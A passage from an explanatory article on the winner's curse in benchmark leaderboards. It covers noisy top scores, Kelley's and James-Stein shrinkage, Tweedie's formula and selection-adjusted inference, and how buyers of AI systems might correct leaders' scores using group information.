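Researchers often call the highest reported score on a benchmark the state of the art and judge new methods against it. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, point out that this record is the maximum of many noisy scores. They studied classifiers, programs that sort items such as images into categories, and measured how far the top score exceeds the best true accuracy. This gap equals the winner's curse when all the systems are equally accurate, but is smaller when they are not, because it leaves out how far the winner's true accuracy falls below the best.

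In their simplest example, 1,000 classifiers guess the results of 20 coin flips. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A given classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 18%.

A more realistic example has 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and a test of 3,000 items. The top score averages 91.73%. With only 100 classifiers it averages 91.35%, and with 5,000 it averages 91.96%. Test size makes more difference. With 1,000 classifiers, the top score averages 92.94% on a test of 1,000 items and 90.96% on a test of 10,000.

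An inflated record can hide real progress. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, high enough to count as significantly better than 90% on this test. It has only about a 10% chance of reaching 91.73%, the old record's expected value. A researcher who required new methods to beat the record would therefore reject it about nine times out of ten, even though it is better than all 1,000 competitors.

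Møllersen and Holsbø then made the example more realistic. When they spread the true accuracies evenly between 87.5% and 90%, the top score's excess over 90% fell from 1.73 to 1.30 percentage points. When they kept the classifiers equally accurate but gave their results a correlation of 0.36, it fell to 1.40 points, close to the 1.38 that the factor √(1 − r) predicts. Both changes together reduced it to 1.01 points. The correlation also nearly doubled the top score's standard deviation, from 0.18 to 0.35 points.

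The correlation may be too low. Møllersen and Holsbø derived it from earlier results for image classifiers that were 75.6% accurate and agreed with each other 85% of the time. Their formula for agreement gives a correlation of about 0.59 for these figures, which would reduce the excess to about 1.1 points if the classifiers were equally accurate.

Møllersen and Holsbø also estimated the best true performance in three competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. In a 2024 contest to predict obesity risk, 3,498 teams were tested on 13,840 cases, and the winner scored 91.16%. They first treated every team's observed score as its true score and simulated the contest again. The top score then averaged 91.59%, well above the real result, which suggests that noise had already spread out the observed scores. They then cut off the highest assumed true scores at the point where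 the simulated top score matched the real one. This gave an estimated best true accuracy of 90.62%, about half a percentage point below the winning score. In the real contest, 1,134 teams scored above that estimate.

Møllersen and Holsbø report that shrinking the scores gave similar results to cutting off the highest values. In a contest to identify diseases in cassava leaves, the winning score of 91.32% was almost a percentage point ahead of second place, and their method made no correction. A large lead can be genuine even when thousands of teams take part.

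The largest correction was for a 2020 contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers were scored on the probability that they give a randomly chosen melanoma a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless mark. The winner scored 0.949, but Møllersen and Holsbø estimated the best true value at just under 0.90. They treated the teams' errors as independent, which they acknowledge makes the correction too large. They still expect a substantial bias because fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed melanomas. Much of the noise in each score therefore came from roughly 150 or fewer cancer cases.

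## Theory: when shrinkage changes which system to choose

A buyer should usually still choose the top-scoring system over the runner-up, even though the top score is probably too high. Shrinkage moves each score towards a reference value by an amount that grows with the score's noise. This lowers the leader's estimate, but it can change the order of the systems only if their reference values or noise levels differ.

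### When the top scorer stays on top

Suppose that systems A and B belong to the same group and that the benchmark is equally reliable for both. Applying Kelley's equation to each score and subtracting one estimate from the other gives:

difference between estimates = ρ × (A's score − B's score)

The group mean cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, and ρ is positive for any test that measures something, so the system with the higher score also has the higher estimate. With a group mean of 55 and a reliability of 0.8, for example, scores of 75 and 73 become estimates of 71 and 69.4, and the lead falls from 2 points to 1.6.

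The order stays the same even if true scores do not follow a normal distribution, provided that all the systems attempt the same number of independent pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose a system's true score could be either 80% or 75%. Changing one result from a fail to a pass multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by (0.80 × 0.25)/(0.75 × 0.20), or about 1.33. The factor in favour of the higher score is above 1 for any other pair too, so every extra pass makes higher true scores more likely and raises the estimate.

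The leader can be the best choice even when it isn't very likely to be the best system. Among the strong systems in the SWE-bench Verified example, reliability was 0.55 and the standard error was 1.8 points. If two systems' errors are normal and independent, the one with a one-point lead has about a 61% chance of having the higher true score of the two. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about 76%. In both cases, a buyer choosing one of two equally priced systems should choose the leader.

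When prices differ, shrinking the lead can change the decision. Suppose a point of performance is worth $1,000 a month to a company, and the leading system costs $2,000 a month more than a rival that scores 3 points lower. The observed lead seems to be worth $3,000 a month. At a reliability of 0.55, the expected lead is 1.65 points, worth $1,650 a month. That is less than the extra $2,000, so the company should buy the cheaper system.

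To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend ranking the options by their shrunken estimates instead of the original ones. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that quotes their advice, points out that this will usually leave the choice unchanged and is mainly useful for setting a realistic budget. The commenter notes an exception when the value of some options is better known than that of others.

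### The lead a system from a weaker group needs

If A comes from a group with a lower mean than B's group, Kelley's equation pulls A's score towards a lower value. A has the higher estimate only if:

ρ × A's score + (1 − ρ) × A's group mean > ρ × B's score + (1 − ρ) × B's group mean

Moving the group means to the right-hand side and dividing by ρ gives the lead that A needs:

required lead = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × difference between the group means

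If the reliability is 0.8 and the means are 15 points apart, A must lead B by more than 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points. If B scores 75, A must therefore score more than 78.75. If A scored 77, it would be ahead on the leaderboard, but B would be the better choice.

The required lead rises quickly as reliability falls. With the same gap of 15 points, it is about half a point at a reliability of 0.97 and the full 15 points at 0.5. Here ρ is the reliability within each group. It follows from the definition of reliability that:

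(1 − ρ)/ρ = variance of errors / variance of true scores within a group

Group membership therefore matters most when the test is noisy and the members of each group are similar. Using four times as many tasks would cut the error variance to a quarter and the required lead from 3.75 points to 0.94. The required lead also falls to 0.94 points if both systems attempt the same tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, because three quarters of the error variance cancels out when the systems are compared.

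### Scores with unequal noise

Shrinkage can also reverse the order within a single group if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one system passes 80% of 100 tasks and another passes 79% of 1,000 tasks of the same kind. Both come from a group whose true scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 4 points.

An appendix to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the formula for this case. It has the same form as Kelley's equation, except that each score has its own reliability:

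reliability of one score = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + error variance of that score)

The variance of the true scores is 4², or 16. The error variance is p(1 − p)/N, converted to squared percentage points.

| | 80% on 100 tasks | 79% on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 16 | 1.7 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Estimated true score | 75% | 78% |

The system with the lower score has the higher estimate and about an 85% chance of being the better system. The higher-scoring system would have to pass 85 of its 100 tasks to overtake it.

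This reversal depends on how much true scores vary across the group. If their standard deviation were more than about 11 points, an 80% would be less surprising, and the system with 100 tasks would have the higher estimate. Below the group mean, shrinkage instead helps the system tested on fewer tasks, as in Aigner and Cain's example of a less reliable test. A system that passes 60% of 100 tasks has an estimate of 66%, while one that passes 61% of 1,000 has an estimate of 62%.

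Another commenter on the same essay illustrates the problem with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine have large random errors, which the commenter produced by simulating dice, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label gets 5 fewer coins than the exact box holds. Shrinkage would have avoided the mistake. The nine labels vary hardly more than they would from the dice alone, so the best estimate for the box marked 60 is close to their average of 48.6, which is below 50.

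### When an extreme success is a bad sign

If two systems come from the same group and attempt the same number of tasks, the one with the higher score still has the higher estimate after shrinkage. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, describe a different situation, in which a spectacular success is evidence of below-average ability.

They studied forecasts of rare, extreme events, such as a product becoming a huge hit. Someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict such an event, because it seldom happens. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, explains that people who overreact to signals make these predictions more often, so they are also more likely to have made one that came true.

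For example, suppose an economic boom happens in 5% of years. Careful forecasters predict a boom in 1% of years and half of those predictions are right, so they correctly predict a boom in 0.5% of years. Reckless forecasters predict a boom in 20% of years and a tenth of those predictions are right, so they correctly predict a boom in 2% of years. If the two types are equally common, four out of five forecasters who have just correctly predicted a boom are reckless. Yet careful forecasters are right in 95% of years, and reckless ones in only 79%.

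Denrell and Fang derived their result from a formal model. They found that data from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters were consistent with it.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews related models. In one, published by James March in 1991, the competitor with the most variable results tends to win if there are enough competitors, even if its average is low. The paper also describes an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 music chart. When acts reached the top 20, their next single peaked no higher than 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had better prospects for their next single.

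These results require that luck varies more for some competitors than for others, and that the observer cannot tell which are which. A benchmark on which every system attempts the same tasks once does not meet this condition, because the number of tasks limits every system's luck in the same way. The condition could be met if one developer enters a single system while another secretly tests fifty versions and publishes the best score. A very high score would then be partly a sign of many hidden attempts.

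### Which group an AI system belongs to

Like pupils, AI systems belong to many groups at once, and a system's model and scaffold may even come from different companies. A buyer could compare a system with:

- other systems from the same developer;
- other models in the same family, which usually share a design, sources of training data and training methods;
- other entries with the same underlying model or the same scaffold;
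- other models with a similar amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or a similar release date.

The most useful reference value is the best prediction of the system's true score that anyone could make before seeing its result. A narrower group resembles the system more closely, but its mean is less certain because it has fewer members. Scores can vary a lot even within a very narrow group, as they do for Claude Fable 5.1 at different effort settings.

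A buyer can also combine several groups in one prediction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, from its training compute, release period and developer. They corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction. Their equation is:

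log-odds of score = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect

Small developers are the baseline, so their developer effect is zero. The effect for the latest period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.692. For a small developer's model from that period with 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the log-odds are −21.10 + 19.725 + 0.692 = −0.683, which corresponds to an expected score of 34%. Google's developer effect is 0.627, so a Google model from the same period with the same compute has an expected score of 49%.

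Suppose a small company adapts a Google model of this size and releases it under its own name. The adapted model scores 60% on a new test of the same kind, which has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The table, calculated with Mertens and colleagues' coefficients, shows how the estimate of the model's true score depends on the reference group.

| Reference group | Expected score before the test | Estimate after a score of 60% |
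|---|---|---|
| Small developers, 10²⁵ operations, latest period | 34% | 55% |
| Google, 10²⁵ operations, latest period | 49% | 58% |
| Google, 10²⁴ operations, latest period | 30% | 54% |
| Google, 10²⁵ operations, earliest period (to September 2023) | 32% | 54% |
| Microsoft, 10²⁵ operations, latest period | 67% | 61% |

Either of the first two rows could describe the adapted model, and they differ by 3 points. The third row shows the effect of a tenfold error in the compute figure. Such errors are possible because Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for large proprietary models. If the model had come from Microsoft, the same 60% would have been below expectations, and shrinkage would have raised it.

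### How well these groups predict scores

In Mertens and colleagues' full set of models, compute, period and developer together account for 53% of the variation in log-odds, with compute accounting for 32% and developer for 14%. The other 47% comes from differences between individual models that these factors don't explain. In smaller sets limited to major developers, the developer's share is as high as 34%.

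Models from the same developer vary widely in how effectively they use compute. After adjusting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. By their equation, this gap is roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on predicting performance from compute, also notes substantial differences between models with similar training compute.

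This variation limits how much a developer's record should affect a choice. If the unexplained differences are roughly normal, a gap of 30 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. Under the required-lead formula, if both systems score around 50%, a small developer's model then needs to beat a Google model with the same compute by only about half a point on 500 independent tasks, or about 2.5 points on 100.

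The developer effects are uncertain. OpenAI's is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, and moving it by one standard error either way gives an OpenAI model with 10²⁵ operations an expected score from 36% to 69%. Mertens and colleagues' data also leave out reasoning models and end in March 2025, so they cannot provide a reference value for the systems that led the Intelligence Index in November 2026.

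Model families may be a better guide than developers. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Their hierarchical method estimates differences between families and between models at the same time. Each family has a baseline ability in each of four skills, including mathematics and following instructions, and a model's size and amount of training data raise or lower its predicted ability from that baseline. The method treats the families' abilities as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for a family with few results stays close to the average of all families.

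Cai and colleagues tested the predictions by withholding the results of models such as Qwen-2-72B while keeping those of smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the withheld scores. Most intervals were narrow, but those for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, were wide. This is good evidence that the results of a family's smaller models help predict the scores of its larger ones, but it does not test predictions for a family with no earlier results.

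Cai and colleagues call their families a "working grouping". They put a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, in a different family from the original because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Their comparison of the Yi-1.5 models with fine-tuned chat versions suggests that the best group may depend on the skill. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but differed little in the other skills. The original model's record would therefore be a reasonable reference for a chat version's mathematics score, but a poor one for its instruction-following score.

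An earlier method by Ruan and colleagues also gives each family its own relationship between scale and ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this method predicts scores better than compute or model size alone. Cai and colleagues argue that it fits poorly and predicts weakly because it estimates so many separate coefficients. They could both be right, since a method can use information about a model's family inefficiently and still predict better than compute alone.

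Researchers also use hierarchical methods for nested test data, such as repeated attempts within tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with this structure. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore the nesting give biased estimates and may suggest differences between models that do not exist. A hierarchical model could include the developer as another level, but the benefit would depend on how similar each developer's systems are.

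### The case against using group information

A developer's past systems are a useful guide to a new one only if it resembles them. A new training method can make it differ, and a buyer may not know that the method has changed. Mertens and colleagues estimate a single fixed effect for each developer, so any later improvement in its methods counts as an unexplained feature of individual models. Some of these features are large. Relative to what their developers' records predicted, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did worse than Meta's Llama 2 70B by 1.3 units of log-odds. This gap exceeds the difference between any two of the ten major developers' effects, although GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain. The group averages also change quickly.

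Using group information puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In the example from Mertens and colleagues' data, the expected scores for small developers and Google are 15 points apart, so at a reliability of 0.8 a small developer's model must score 3.75 points higher than a Google model to receive the same estimate. Suppose the small developer's model has a true score of 60% and the Google model 58%. Over many tests, the estimates would average about 55% for the small developer's model and 56% for Google's, and a buyer relying on them would usually choose the worse system. As in hiring, the adjustment would penalise a good newcomer for others' weak results, even if it reduced errors overall. An established developer could also raise its expected score by keeping its weaker models off the leaderboard.

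Zaslavsky's objection about runners with weights applies here too, for instance when a leaderboard tests a model in a poor scaffold that the buyer will replace.

Some critics doubt that a buyer can choose a sound reference value. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an online post about choosing which charitable projects to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. This is less of a problem with a leaderboard, because a buyer can estimate the sampling error from the number of tasks and see how many other systems scored on the same tasks. But the buyer still has to decide which of those systems are comparable. Xu and colleagues avoid this decision by adjusting each score according to its place on the leaderboard, regardless of which system earned it. A developer's record therefore has no effect on the adjustment.

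A buyer can often run more tests instead. Longer exams are often impractical for pupils, but a company can give two AI systems several hundred new tasks in a few days if it has suitable tasks and a way to score them. Because the results come from the systems themselves, they reduce the weight of any group information. The tests may be expensive, however. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. At that rate, running 500 new tasks would cost about $13,000 for that system alone, before the cost of writing and checking them.

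For a company about to sign a large contract, that may be a small price for not having to rely on the developer's record. A buyer with results from only 50 or 100 tasks and no budget for more has more reason to use the record, particularly if the new system is a larger version of models that have performed consistently. If the developer has just changed its training methods, or its earlier systems varied widely in performance, the record adds little even to a short test.

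## Theory: what shrinkage can and cannot correct

Kelley's equation requires the group's mean and the test's reliability, and most leaderboards report neither. A buyer can estimate both from the scores of all the systems, a method called empirical Bayes. The resulting shrunken scores have less total error across the group than the raw scores, but they can still leave most of the winner's curse in place if the best systems form a tight cluster at the top of a much wider field.

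### Estimating Kelley's equation from the scores

The best-known version is the James-Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. When the group mean comes from the scores themselves, the formula is:

estimated true score = group mean + [1 − (k − 3)σ²/S] × (observed score − group mean)

Here k is the number of systems, σ is the standard error of each score, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and their mean. Dividing S by k − 1 gives the variance of the observed scores, and dividing σ² by that variance gives the share of it that comes from noise, 1 − ρ. The expression in square brackets therefore estimates the reliability ρ. The formula uses k − 3 because, with k − 1, the noise in S would make the estimated share of noise too large on average. If the expression in brackets is negative, the usual practice is to set it to zero, which gives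 every system the group mean.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews a version of the James-Stein estimator that shrinks each score towards a guess made in advance. With three or more scores, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw scores, whatever the true scores are. For example, ten raw scores, each with an error variance of 1, have an expected total squared error of 10. The James-Stein estimates have an expected total of 2 if every guess is right, and this rises towards 10 as the guesses get worse.

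### Roberto Clemente's batting average

Efron and Morris tried the method on baseball, where players' later results could stand in for their true scores. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted their batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente led with 18 hits, an average of .400. The group's mean was .265, and the James-Stein formula gives an estimated reliability of 0.212, so Clemente's estimate is:

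.265 + 0.212 × (.400 − .265) = .294

Clemente batted .346 for the rest of the season. The raw average was .054 too high and the shrunken estimate was .052 too low, so shrinkage hardly improved the prediction for the leader.

Shrinkage did much better for the group. The shrunken estimates were closer than the raw averages to the later averages of 16 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was about 70% lower. Frank Robinson, who had the second-highest raw average at .378, had an estimate of .289 and went on to bat .298.

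Clemente was also deliberately included as a presumed outlier, according to Swarthmore College's notes on the data. He had already won four batting titles, so his own record would have been a better reference value than the average of the other players. The formula could not use that record, so it treated his .400 like anyone else's.

One remedy is to limit how far the formula can move an extreme score. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) discusses this option for groups with a few real outliers. The limit would have helped with Clemente, but it would also leave most of the luck in the score of a leader that was merely lucky. Dimmery and colleagues preferred full shrinkage because they worried more about excessive optimism.

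### Tweedie's formula

The James-Stein estimator uses the same reliability for every score. Tweedie's formula allows the correction to vary along the scale:

estimated true score = observed score + σ² × slope of the log density of observed scores

The density describes how common each observed score is. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the formula to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins and recommends it as a simple way to correct the largest of many estimates.

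The formula follows from the shape of normal errors. A system with true score t can produce an observed score x, and the normal curve gives the chance of an error of that size. If x rises slightly, this chance changes at a proportional rate of (t − x)/σ². Averaging over all the true scores that could have produced x gives the proportional rate at which the density itself changes, which is the slope of its logarithm:

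slope of log density at x = (average true score of systems that scored x − x)/σ²

Multiplying by σ² and adding x gives Tweedie's formula. The distribution of true scores does not appear in it, so a buyer needs to know only the noise variance and the density of the observed scores. If that density is normal, the slope of its logarithm is the mean minus x, divided by the observed variance, and the formula becomes Kelley's equation.

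The correction depends on how quickly the number of systems changes near a given score. On SWE-bench Verified, σ² is about 3.3. Suppose that near the top of the leaderboard the number of systems halves with each extra point. The slope of the log density is then −0.69, and the correction lowers a system's estimate by about 2.3 points. Many more systems sit just below that system than just above it, so it is more likely to be a weaker system that had good luck than a stronger one that had bad luck. If the number halves only every five points, the correction is about 0.5 points. There is no correction where the density is flat, and just below a large cluster of systems the correction raises the estimate.

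Estimating the slope takes many scores. In genetics, where researchers apply the formula to very large numbers of variants, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a procedure that starts by dividing the range of scores into equal intervals. A leaderboard may have only a handful of systems within a few points of the leader, and none above it. The estimated slope at the top score, which is the one the buyer most needs, then depends heavily on the curve the analyst chooses to fit.

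### Why a Bayesian makes no extra correction for the winner

Kelley's equation takes the same form whether a buyer chose a system at random or chose it because it came first among a hundred. That seems wrong, since only the second system was picked for its high score. The statistician Philip Dawid discussed this puzzle in 1994, and Senn (2008) calls it Dawid's selection paradox in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*.

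A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution of the true scores that seem plausible before the test. She updates it with the observed scores to get a posterior distribution, and uses its mean as the estimate of the true score. Because the observed scores already determine which system won, learning the winner's name adds no information and doesn't change the posterior.

Senn illustrated this by simulating drugs whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The measurement errors had a variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. Each of 1,000 runs tested ten drugs. Senn picked a drug at random in half of the runs and the drug with the highest result in the other half. The slope of the line predicting true effects from observed ones was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners.

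The winners had more luck, but their scores were also higher, and the equation subtracts more from a higher score. In Senn's example, the best of ten results averages about 3.4, which shrinks to 0.7. The best of a hundred averages about 5.6, which shrinks to 1.1. Both shrunken estimates are correct on average. Adding competitors increases the correction only by raising the top score.

This requires the right prior. Senn's first prior treats the drugs as independent draws from a population whose mean and spread are known, so we can learn nothing about the winner from the other drugs' results. But chemists often test a class of similar compounds, and the other compounds' results then help us estimate how good the class is. Senn added variation between classes to the prior without changing what the prior implies for a single drug tested alone.

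Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the top result among 100 compounds is 3, and the other 99 average 1. If the compounds are independent, the winner's estimate is 2. If all the variation lies between classes, so that compounds in the same class are equally good, the estimate falls to 1.0. If three quarters of the variation lies within classes, the estimate is about 2.2. The data are the same in all three cases, so a buyer who relies on the Bayesian argument has to describe how the systems cluster as well as how widely they vary.

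### Guarantees for fixed true scores

Frequentist statisticians usually want a method that works without a prior. They treat each system's true score as a fixed, unknown number and ask how the method would perform if the test were repeated many times. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) point out that guarantees such as unbiasedness hold only before anyone has seen the data, and can fail for results selected afterwards.

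Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, developed estimates that keep their guarantees after selection. For each possible true score, their conditional method calculates how the winner's observed score would be distributed given that it had to beat the runner-up's. The method chooses the true score that puts the actual result at the median of this distribution. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever system wins and whatever the true scores are.

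The table shows the method's results for a winner that scores 79% with a standard error of 1.8 points, assuming the systems' errors are normal and independent.

| Lead over the runner-up, in percentage points | Conditional estimate of the winner's true score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 77.3% |
| 0.2 | 68% |

The conditional estimate leaves a clear winner's score unchanged. But if a system passes 79% of 500 tasks and wins by a single task, or 0.2 points, the estimate falls to 68%, which is not a sensible forecast. A very narrow win is weak evidence about how good the winner is, and the conditional estimate becomes extremely noisy.

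Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It keeps the estimate inside an interval wide enough to cover the true scores of all the systems at once with high probability. With ten systems, their default settings would stop the estimate for a winner that scored 79% from falling below about 72.7%. The drawback is that the hybrid method's guarantee holds only on average over the systems that might have won, and only approximately for the estimate itself.

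They used the methods to re-examine JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for people who had dropped out of high school. At the most successful of its 13 sites, in San Jose, the programme raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When 12 new sites tried to copy it, the estimated effect was −$1,135. San Jose had been chosen partly for its high result, and in simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the effect itself must have differed, perhaps because the new sites lacked San Jose's links with local employers. If an AI system that won by a wide margin does worse than expected on new tasks, its buyer should likewise look for causes other than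 selection.

Later methods aim for narrower intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method never fully reduces to an ordinary interval, even when the winner is obvious, because it reserves part of its error allowance in advance. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the choice of winners and reports narrower intervals than existing methods. It gives top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

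### Two different questions

The Bayesian and frequentist answers can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose Clemente's true average was .346 and he could repeat his 45 turns at bat many times. His raw averages would centre on .346, but the shrunken estimates would centre on about .282, so a frequentist would call the method badly biased for Clemente.

A Bayesian averages over the true scores that could lie behind one result, in this case the true averages of all the players who might have batted .400. If the prior is right, most of these players are less able than Clemente and had better luck, and their true averages centre on the shrunken estimate. A frequentist instead holds one set of true scores fixed and averages over the results it could produce.

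A company that buys many systems over several years and has good data on how such systems vary can reasonably use the Bayesian estimate to forecast its total benefit. A buyer who has no reliable prior, or who needs a defensible figure for a single contract, has more reason to use the hybrid method.

Correcting the estimate can also make a decision harder. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, consider a firm that already has a well-tested option and wants to be confident that a challenger is better, and to know whether the improvement justifies the cost of switching. Removing bias usually makes an estimate noisier, which may hide a real improvement. They found that no correction was best for every purpose.

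### A tight cluster in a wide field

Suppose a leaderboard covers everything from old, weak systems to the newest ones, and that true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 tasks and an error variance of 3.3, the reliability is:

400/(400 + 3.3) = 0.99

A leader with 79%, 30 points above the mean of the whole field, loses only about 0.25 points. Now suppose that the leader belongs to a cluster of ten systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The reliability within the cluster is:

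2.25/(2.25 + 3.3) = 0.41

If the errors are independent, the top score in such a cluster is on average about 3.6 points above the cluster's mean. Applying Kelley's equation within the cluster lowers that score by about 0.6 × 3.6, or 2.2 points, which is also the expected winner's curse for ten such systems. Shrinking towards the mean of the whole field therefore removes only about a ninth of the curse.

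In Tweedie's formula, the correction to the leader's score depends on the slope of the log density of observed scores at that point. A single normal curve fitted to the whole field slopes gently there because it spreads the systems over a wide range. The real density drops steeply there because the leader is on the upper side of the cluster, so the fitted curve corrects too little. Adding more weak systems makes the fitted curve wider and the correction smaller, although the leading systems are just as lucky as before.

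Andrews and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked American neighbourhoods by how much children from poorer families later earned. The usual empirical Bayes method assumes that true values follow a normal distribution once each neighbourhood's known characteristics are taken into account. In their simulations, this method reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. In the worst area, its intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time, and coverage was lower on average where the normal distribution fitted badly. More flexible priors can help, but they knew of no proof that empirical Bayes corrects the winner's curse in general. A later section reports how one such method performed on simulated leaderboards.

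Shared luck can cause the opposite mistake. If all ten systems attempt the same tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the error variance, about 0.8, comes from errors that differ between systems. The observed scores in the cluster then have a variance of about 2.25 + 0.8, or 3.1. The James-Stein formula assumes independent errors, in which case luck alone would produce a variance of 3.3. With ten systems and an observed variance of 3.1, the formula gives an estimated reliability of only about 0.17 and moves the leader's score more than four fifths of the way to the cluster's mean. The correct reliability for comparing these systems is about 0.73, so the score should move only about a quarter of the way.

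### Finding the cluster

If the buyer uses observed scores to cut the weak systems and then applies Kelley's equation to the rest, the group mean in the equation will be too high. This is because systems with good luck pass the cutoff while equally good systems with bad luck miss it.

For example, suppose that many systems all have a true score of 77%, and a buyer defines the leading group as those that scored above 77%. The group's observed scores will average about 78.5%. Their variance will be about 1.2, well below the 3.3 that luck produces among all the systems, because the buyer has cut off the lower half. The estimated reliability is therefore zero, and every system in the group gets an estimate of 78.5%. Even full shrinkage leaves the winner's estimate 1.5 points too high.

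A cluster can also be too broad. If the leader really is much better than the systems just below it, grouping it with them pulls its estimate down too far, as happened with Clemente. From a single set of scores, an analyst often cannot tell an exceptional system from the luckiest member of an ordinary group.

The safest solution is to define the group without using these scores. A buyer could include all the systems that major developers released in the past six months, or those that did well on a different benchmark. A statistical model can also estimate the clusters and the true scores together, and account for uncertainty about which cluster each system belongs to. But with only a few systems near the top, its estimates will depend a good deal on its assumptions. Xu and colleagues sort systems into tiers using the same scores, but they use the tiers to show which ranks are uncertain and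 calculate their score adjustments separately.

### Low average error and an unbiased winner

The James-Stein guarantee covers the total squared error over a group, which may not be what a buyer of one system cares about. *Stein's paradox and batting averages* (2018) quotes Efron and Trevor Hastie, who describe shrinkage as improving overall performance "at a possible danger to individual estimates."

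The estimates that shrinkage makes less accurate tend to be the extreme ones. Dimmery and colleagues took results from 17 experiments at Facebook, each comparing between 3 and 72 versions of a message, and treated them as true values in simulations with smaller samples. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by about 15% on average and made the estimates more accurate for at least 85% of the versions. The estimates that became less accurate were those for the extreme versions, and their intervals also missed the true value more often.

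Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied empirical Bayes to language models with the explicit aim of lowering average error. They wanted to know how accurate a model was on each of many topics, when some topics had only ten or so questions. Their estimate for each topic was:

estimate = w × observed accuracy + (1 − w) × predicted accuracy

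The prediction came from a regression that used the model's results on other topics, its stated confidence and the text of the topic. The weight w was the reliability of each topic's score, calculated separately as in the earlier comparison of systems tested on 100 and 1,000 tasks. Scores for topics with few questions therefore moved further towards their predictions.

Fogliato and colleagues tested four small models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on a range of datasets. They drew 1,000 small samples of questions from each dataset and treated accuracy on the full dataset as the truth. On the multiple-choice datasets, empirical Bayes had an average squared error about 30% lower than raw accuracies and 20% lower than the regression alone. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench collection, where raw accuracies were already precise, empirical Bayes was slightly worse.

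This is good evidence for using the method to profile a model's strengths and weaknesses, but Fogliato and colleagues averaged the errors over all topics and did not examine the winners separately, so the estimate for a model's best topic may still be biased. A correction can lower the average error while leaving the top score too high, as in the wide field above. An unbiased estimate for the winner can also be less accurate than a biased one, because the conditional method's errors are very large when the lead is narrow.

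### Errors that do not average zero

Shrinkage corrects for luck, which would average out over many sets of tasks. It cannot remove an error that is there every time. Suppose contamination adds 5 points to every system's score. The group mean also rises by 5 points, so Kelley's equation gives:

ρ × (observed score + 5) + (1 − ρ) × (group mean + 5) = original estimate + 5

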